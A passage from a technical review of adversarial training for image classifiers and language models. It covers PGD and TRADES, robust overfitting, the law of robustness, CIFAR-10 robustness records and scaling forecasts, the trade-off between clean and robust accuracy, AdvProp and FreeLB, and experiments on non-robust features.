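Deep networks have no such formula for the inner maximum, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The program runs PGD from a random starting point on each image in a small training batch, then uses the gradient of the loss on only the altered images to update the parameters and lower that loss. When the same image comes up again, PGD starts from a new random point and attacks the updated network.

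The last part of the step treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst-case change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

### Why one-step attacks were not enough

The fast gradient sign method gives only one altered version of each image, and the pattern of changes depends on the correct label. A network can learn to recognise these patterns and even read the label from them, which is called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on these images with a large budget did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD. One-step training works reasonably well with a small budget, because the loss is nearly linear inside the ball and a single step ends up close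 to where many steps would.

Multi-step attacks with random starts produce a much more varied set of images, which are harder for a network to fit using a shortcut. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a network trained on such images kept 89.3% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

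The networks also had to be large. A straight line may separate two sets of points and still cut through the squares of allowed changes around them, so a robust boundary has to bend more than an ordinary one. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD on MNIST, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify digits accurately when trained on ordinary images. Widening the networks reduced the worst-case loss.

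### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already be wrong about the original, or it may be right about the original and change its answer somewhere in the ball. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each kind of failure its own term. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

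where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $\ell$ measures disagreement. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$.) The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change of prediction within the ball, whether or not the prediction was right, and so pushes the boundary between classes away from the images. The search for $\delta$ has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the disagreement is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

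The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between the two aims. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased a small network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6%, but reduced its clean accuracy. With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD, while Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.0% under the same attack.

### A gap between training images and test images

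The new objective created a generalisation problem that ordinary training hardly has. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed that an adversarially trained network could classify the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. The network had learned to resist attacks on the 50,000 training images, but this resistance only partly carried over to new images from the same source.

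Schmidt and colleagues showed that such a gap can arise in a very simple setting. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d$ coordinates, drawn as $x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$. The vector $\theta^*$ is the unknown class average, with coordinates of typical size 1, and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so that in high dimensions each coordinate is mostly noise. One labelled example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy: take $w = yx$ as the weights and answer with the sign of the weighted sum. For 99% robust accuracy, the number of examples $n$ that a learner needs is

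$$\frac{c}{\log d}\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$, once $\epsilon$ is large enough for one example not to suffice.

With 10,000 coordinates and $\sigma = 5$, weights from a single example give a new example of class +1 a score of about 10,000, with a typical variation of 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who may shift each coordinate by 0.25 can therefore subtract $0.25 \times 4.1 \times 10{,}000$, or about 10,200, which is more than the typical score. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then subtracts only about 5,400, and the classifier is almost always right even under attack. The noise has little effect on clean accuracy because it mostly cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates, but an attacker can choose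 the direction of each shift so that the effects add up instead.

The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. After a few examples, the best estimate of the class average is small in every coordinate. An attacker can shift each new example by that estimate, which cancels everything learned from the examples, so the learner can do no better than guess. The same shift defeats every algorithm, so this simple model also reproduces the transfer of adversarial examples between networks.

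The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data, though. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each one to erase any change smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a built-in rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, so early successes on MNIST were a poor guide to how well defences would work on photographs.

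Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability requires only that the prediction stay the same throughout the ball, so a developer can train for it on unlabelled images. The second term of TRADES is also a stability term. Their method improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that in some settings more data widens the generalisation gap between robust and standard models.

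Long training on attacked images raises the error on attacked test images, an effect that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test accuracy seldom suffers. They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured the error on attacked test images throughout. The error was 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the size of the parameter updates, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

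This finding changed the apparent value of several newer methods. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, had an error of 43.2% against PGD, while TRADES had reported 43.4%. The TRADES figure also depended on early stopping, and its error was 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end. In both comparisons the best point was chosen using test images, which slightly understates the error for both methods. Larger networks did not prevent the overfitting, and none of the standard remedies clearly beat early stopping, with the partial exception of extra unlabelled images.

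### The law of robustness

Network size has a theory of its own. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that causes it, so a small constant rules out adversarial examples with small changes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered $n$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each and labels that contain some random noise. They proved that if a function with $p$ parameters fits the data more closely than the noise level, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

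$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data. Fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore has only about an $e^{-nd/L^2}$ chance of matching $n$ random labels. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$.

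Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, since digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. The law then requires between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times more than any robust ImageNet network had at the time.

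The law sets a lower limit on network size and covers only the fit to training data and the $L_2$ norm, so a network can satisfy it and still fail on attacked test images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later proved versions without the law's isoperimetry condition. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, keeps the original rate for data with heavier tails, as long as the network is not too large relative to the number of examples. Peter also cites work on one simple kind of network that stays fragile at every size.

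Bubeck and Sellke had left open how the law relates to robust generalisation. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. Let $s^2$ be the noise in the labels, $\hat R$ the squared error on unaltered training images, $L$ the Lipschitz constant and $\rho$ the attacker's $L_2$ budget. The difference between attacked test error and attacked training error is then at least

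$$s^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2$$

A smooth network that has memorised some of the noise does well on attacked training images, because its output hardly changes within each ball. It cannot predict fresh noise, so its test error stays at $s^2$ or above, and a gap opens between training and test error. This also suggests why early stopping helps, since it ends training before the network has memorised much noise.

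In their other main result, More and colleagues recover a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data. The bound grows as $n^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. This is a weak result for images, because the bound barely grows when $d$ is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a thousand times more data would raise the bound by about 0.2%. When they restrict the analysis to functions with small error, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget, which may make it more useful.

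### The CIFAR-10 record from 2017 to 2026

Theory thus suggested using more data and larger networks, and these have produced most of the progress on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. The first two figures were measured with a weaker attack than the rest, so they are somewhat too high by comparison.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
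| 2017 | 45.8% | 20-step PGD | Training on multi-step attacks |
| 2019 | 56.6% | 20-step PGD | TRADES |
| 2023 | 70.69% | AutoAttack | Tens of millions of images from a diffusion model |
| 2023 | 71.07% | AutoAttack | Modified network architecture |
| 2024 | 73.71% | AutoAttack | More generated images, and a better balance of data and network size |
| 2024 | 75.28% | AutoAttack | MeanSparse, a modification made after training |

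After 2019, researchers added unlabelled images to the training data, and then generated ones. The generated sets grew to 50 million images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the 73.71% record with a network trained on 500 million samples, one in eight of them a real CIFAR-10 image. Another network in the paper reached 71.7% when trained on generated images alone.

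*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 75.28% network was still the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in July 2026, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Two higher figures are not comparable with it. Habibi and colleagues reported 76.6% for their oscillator network, but that defence is randomised and has not yet been tested with an attack tailored to it. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of the Bartoldson network and reported a rise from 74.1% to 76.4%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients and designed a special attack to compensate. The layer also uses the other images in the batch to classify each one, which makes the standard test hard to apply.

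### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why such a small problem remained unsolved after years of work. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For images as good as real ones, it is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

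where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. The other letters are constants. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that they had left out of the fit.

It implies that developers should increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate, so with a hundred times more computation they should train a network ten times larger on ten times more images. By this rule, the 2023 record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters did better, at 71.59%, with the same amount of training computation.

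In the long run, robust accuracy is forecast to rise ever more slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record run used a little over $10^{21}$, so this estimate extrapolates by a factor of several hundred million and could easily be wrong by a large margin. It also assumes today's methods, which run an attack inside the training loop and so need about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. A more efficient algorithm would change the estimate.

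To find out what causes the limit, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, then the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions. Assuming people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. Four raters, three people and the AI model GPT-4, labelled the images. An image counted as valid if at least two raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters saw the same wrong object that the network reported. The others showed no clear object. A robust network is unaffected by most meaningless noise, so an attack has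 to change what the picture shows, and in a blurry 32-by-32-pixel image, changing each value by at most 8/255 is sometimes enough. Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person's answer changes too. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The two estimates of 90% support each other less than they seem to. The raters were few and belonged to the team, and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters. Attacking a different network would also have produced different images. The count of invalid images implies a ceiling of about 93%. Still, the study shows that 100% is not a sensible goal for this test, and that the network gets many images wrong that people can read. Excluding the invalid images, the team estimated human accuracy at 96.46%, 17 points above the network's.

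### What the restated problem leaves open

In the LessWrong essay *ironing out the squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis bases the case for optimism on the min–max objective, because a network that solves it has no adversarial examples inside the ball. Attackers use gradients to find images with a high loss, and defenders can use the same gradients to train the network to reduce that loss. Davis also notes that when an attacker is given a larger budget against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the attack edits the digit instead of adding noise, for instance by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Davis concedes that some meaningless marks remain and that attacks that do not rely on gradients can still succeed.

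The essay sets this evidence within a 2018 dispute between two AI-safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that no realistic amount of computing power would remove such errors from networks trained by gradient descent. Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with enough network capacity and data. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points, largely through data and scale, as Christiano's view suggests. But the forecast of $10^{30}$ operations for this one set of tiny images is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

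Davis's central claim is true almost by definition, so its practical value depends on whether training can solve the restated problem. Networks have solved it for the training images but only partly for new ones. The restated problem also assumes that the label stays correct throughout the ball, which the human study shows is false for some images at 8/255. And it does not cover perturbations outside the ball. The MNIST network stayed robust at every budget up to the 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that.

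In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai raised another difficulty, for AI systems that search for actions that score highly on a learned function. Adversarial training requires a list of permitted changes and a correct label for every changed input. A powerful search over possible actions has no obvious limit on the changes it can make, and an action slightly different from a good one may not be good. People could supply the missing labels, but this would be slow and expensive, and Dai suspects that human judgement has adversarial examples too.

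## The effect of robust training on ordinary accuracy

If adversarial training removes a general defect, it should also reduce mistakes on ordinary test images. The earliest experiments gave some reason to hope it would. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test digits. Networks of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The improvement appeared only when the researchers attacked the outputs of each layer, and attacks on the higher layers seemed to help more than attacks on the pixels.

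Goodfellow and colleagues then improved accuracy by altering only the input pixels. One-step adversarial training cut a maxout network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted under ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best competing method of its kind.

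On photographs, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. The loss grows with the budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a smaller network, whose clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. On MNIST, the network classified five more digits in 10,000 correctly at a budget of 0.1, but almost 200 fewer at 0.3. Filling half of each training batch with unaltered images raised CIFAR-10 clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7%, but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

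Tsipras and colleagues also varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, much as adding shifted or cropped copies of the images does. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

### A problem in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues explained the loss of ordinary accuracy with a simple two-class problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny, so it is nearly all noise.

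With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that used a single weak feature would be right 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 99.87% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on the weak features and largely ignore the reliable one. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can then shift every weak feature so that its mean becomes $-\eta y$. The weak features now look as they would for the other class, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature also moves by at most 0.06, but changing its sign would take a shift of more than 1.

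A cleverer classifier cannot escape this conflict. Let $a$ be how often it contradicts both kinds of feature when they point to the same class, and let $b$ be how often it sides with the reliable feature when they disagree. In ordinary data the weak features have the distribution of the correct class, and the reliable feature agrees with them with probability $p$. The clean error rate is therefore

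$$e = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Under attack the weak features point to the wrong class. With probability $p$ the reliable feature disagrees with them, and the classifier is right if it sides with that feature. Otherwise both point the wrong way, and the classifier is right only if it contradicts both. This gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} = (1-p)\,a + p\,b \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,e,$$

where the inequality holds for any $p$ of at least one half. To check it, multiply the expression for $e$ by $p/(1-p)$. The $b$ terms are then equal, and the $a$ term on the right is at least as large as the one on the left.

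For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.5% can have at most 9.5%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95%, which a classifier can achieve by using the reliable feature alone. More data would not raise the limit, because it applies even when the distribution is known exactly.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear method behaves as this argument suggests. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy is over 99% and its robust accuracy is under 1%. Adversarial training removes its reliance on the weak features, and its accuracy is then $p$ on both measures. In a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens in MNIST, adversarial training also removed the weight from weakly predictive pixels.

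### Whether real images contain the conflict

The bound proves that such a conflict can exist but does not show whether photographs contain one. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in this problem changes the true label. They are right in the sense that anyone who knew the distribution would answer −1 after a typical attack on an example of class +1. The weak features then favour class −1 by about 66 million to one, while the reliable feature favours class +1 by only 19 to one.

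Whether this is a flaw depends on what makes an answer correct. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may use brittle patterns that people ignore, which might be why people do worse than networks on some benchmarks. If people judge by $x_1$ alone, the attack does not change their answer, so the attacked input is a genuine adversarial example. But those people would also have 95% clean accuracy, so this kind of conflict can lower a robust network's accuracy only to the human level. Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy above 96% even on attacked CIFAR-10 images, excluding invalid ones. The robust networks described above reach only 80 to 87% on unaltered images, so most of their lost accuracy must have another cause.

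Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ in at least one pixel value by at least 0.212 of the brightness range, or about 54 steps out of 255. The usual attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps. In all four image collections they examined, the smallest distance between classes was at least three times the change an attacker is usually allowed, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

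They then proved that if all possible images of different classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that labels every image correctly, even after any change smaller than $r$. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A change smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays correct. The problem of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its noise makes the classes overlap and its attacker can shift an input by the whole distance between the class averages.

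Distance between images with different labels is a weak requirement, though. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ greatly in at least one of their 3,072 values, so differently labelled CIFAR-10 images would stay about as far apart if someone shuffled the labels at random. A perfect classifier would exist for the shuffled labels too, but nobody could learn it from examples. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of the unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. Adding dropout to one version of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. Ordinary training still had a higher clean accuracy, at about 94%.

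### How correct extra examples can do harm

Raghunathan and colleagues also attribute the loss of accuracy to limited training data. Their ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 networks both fitted the unaltered training images perfectly, so the robust network had enough capacity and lost accuracy only on new images. They reproduced the loss in a problem with one input variable, where the correct output is a staircase. Most inputs fall in the middle of a step, where a straight line through the steps is almost exactly right, and ordinary training finds that line from a few examples. Robust training must also make the output flat around each example, which takes a more complicated curve. With 40 examples, this curve has large errors between them, but with 25,000 it follows the staircase and is more accurate than the line.

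Correctly labelled examples can make a learner worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case. A learner must estimate two weights, whose true values are 1 and 0, and always chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. With no data, it chooses 0 and 0. Adding a correctly labelled example fixes the sum of the weights at 1, and the learner changes its estimates to 0.5 and 0.5. The first estimate is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is wrong. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, the average squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75. One more example with different proportions of the two features would determine both weights and remove the error.

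On this account, the loss of ordinary accuracy from robust training should shrink as data grows, and on CIFAR-10 it did. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy when data is scarce and reduces it when data is plentiful. Part of the disagreement is about MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss. They attribute the difference to better starting parameters, so the earlier MNIST result may reflect a difficulty in training rather than a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

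The 2020 paper also tested a remedy, robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network trains on both these and the original images, in ordinary and attacked form. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network trained with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks trained on equal data fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

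The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%. Tilted photographs resemble images that might appear in the test set, whereas photographs with adversarial noise do not.

### Attacks that stay among natural images

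Stutz and colleagues used this difference to design a form of adversarial training that raises accuracy. Because standard attacks leave the manifold of natural images, they force a network to learn noise patterns in addition to its real task. The alternative describes each image by a short code $z$, from which a generative model, $\mathrm{dec}$, can redraw it. The attacker changes the code, and the network trains on the redrawn picture:

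$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z_i+\zeta), y_i\big)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the change to the code and $\eta$ is its permitted size. Each class has its own generative model, which is meant to keep the label correct.

The method worked best on artificial images of letters, whose manifold the researchers knew exactly because they had generated the images. Test error fell markedly, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on handwritten characters and faded on small pictures of clothing, where the generative model matched the data less well. Training on images adversarially rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared restored the gain, and helped more than training on random changes of the same kind. Standard adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary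 training on the artificial letters. All these images are small and simple, and the benefit depends on a good description of which changes are natural.

### AdvProp and FreeLB

Training on standard pixel attacks can also raise ordinary accuracy, if the network processes attacked and ordinary images slightly differently. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that the two kinds of image have different statistics and interfere with each other through batch normalisation. This common component replaces each internal value $h$ of a network with $(h-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. If a value averages 0 on ordinary images and 2 on attacked ones, $\mu$ is 1 in an evenly mixed batch, which is wrong for both groups.

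The AdvProp method gives the network a main set and an auxiliary set of normalisation layers, which share all other layers. For each batch of ordinary images, the program makes attacked versions using the auxiliary set. It then runs the ordinary images through the main set and the attacked ones through the auxiliary set, adds the two losses, and updates the parameters. After training, the developers discard the auxiliary layers, which make up about 0.5% of the parameters in a large network.

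Xie and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered by size from B0 to B7, and attacks of at most 4/255. Training only on attacked images lowered the accuracy of the medium-sized B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%. AdvProp raised the accuracy of every network. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones, with B7 rising from 84.5% to 85.2%. A larger network, B8, reached 85.5%, higher than a model trained on 3.5 billion additional images. Gains were larger on corrupted images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a gain of 0.8 points for ResNet-50, a widely used older network, in a separate implementation.

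AdvProp shows that attacked images contain information useful for ordinary recognition, and that standard adversarial training loses accuracy partly because of how the network mixes attacked and unaltered images. But its designers aimed for accuracy rather than defence, and the finished network uses the normalisation layers trained on unaltered images. Its high accuracy is therefore not evidence that one network can be both accurate and robust.

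Adversarial training can also improve the ordinary performance of language models. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) alters the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, since nobody can change a word itself by a tiny amount. The method takes several attack steps, collects the gradient for the model's parameters at each one, and then makes a single update. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and of the larger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The altered lists usually match no real word, so the training offers no direct protection against someone who rewrites a sentence.

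### The cost across 186 robust networks

Papers on defences usually report clean accuracy without giving the accuracy the same network would have reached under ordinary training. Bunzel looked for that comparison for all 186 robust networks on RobustBench and found a match for 184. Of these matches, 90 are direct, using a published figure for the same type of network, and 94 are proxies, using a figure for a related type.

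| Images and attack budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

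The largest gap in the table is probably overstated. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly what Bunzel gives for the same proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A comparable network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100 under ordinary training. The average gap of 14.0 points from direct matches is therefore a safer estimate, although it is based on only ten networks.

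Bunzel counts two robust networks that beat their baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the $L_2$ budget and by 0.39 on ImageNet, and also mentions a third that is 0.17 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 exceptions are compared with proxy baselines, and the best directly matched network in that group is 0.84 points behind its baseline. The third network has 70 layers, while its proxy has 40 layers and half the width, so an exact match might well erase the lead. The ImageNet exception is directly matched, but its baseline uses an older training recipe that later ones have improved on.

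Other features of the comparison make the loss of ordinary accuracy look smaller than it is. For example, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks at 8/255 trained on additional data, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too. The loss has still shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary network of that year. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, and the gap was under 14 points. These figures cover only the original classification task, and a robust network can still be a better starting point for learning a new task.

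Some of the remaining loss of accuracy may bring no gain in robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies when an attacker perturbs them by a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening or removing the training attack on these borderline images hardly changed the network's final robustness, although the strength of the attack affected clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

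Their method therefore uses a weaker attack on the borderline images. It also makes two differently cropped or shifted copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. The network is trained so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies, which encourages its output to change gradually. Wang and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard forms of adversarial training and 14 other recent methods. Their theoretical argument assumes a supply of new unlabelled images, but the method reuses altered copies of the training images, which carry less new information.

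## The relabelled-image experiment and what robust models learn

In the artificial two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an accurate classifier relies on thousands of weak features that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain such features too. In their view, attacks work by changing patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice.

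### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted change:

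$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the threat model allows. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with $\gamma = 0$.

The two-class problem contains one feature of each kind. The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.90, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower this only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features, once rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.95, but the same attacker can lower this to −0.95.

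### Training on wrong labels

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could lead a network to the right answers. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and stored the altered image with the target as its label. The changes had an $L_2$ length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. To a person, the results look like normal photographs with wrong labels.

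They then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. With randomly chosen targets, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect, the accuracy was 87.9%.

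In a second, more telling version of the experiment, each image's target was the next class in the list, so every picture of a cat had the label "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would call ordinary cats deer and almost never be right. The network trained on these images was right on 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and gave the next class for only 16.2%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4%.

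Ilyas and colleagues repeated this version but attacked an adversarially trained network. Small changes seldom alter such a network's answer, so they should carry little information about the target class. This time the new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, so it had learned from the visible picture.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that did better on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks learn the same brittle patterns.

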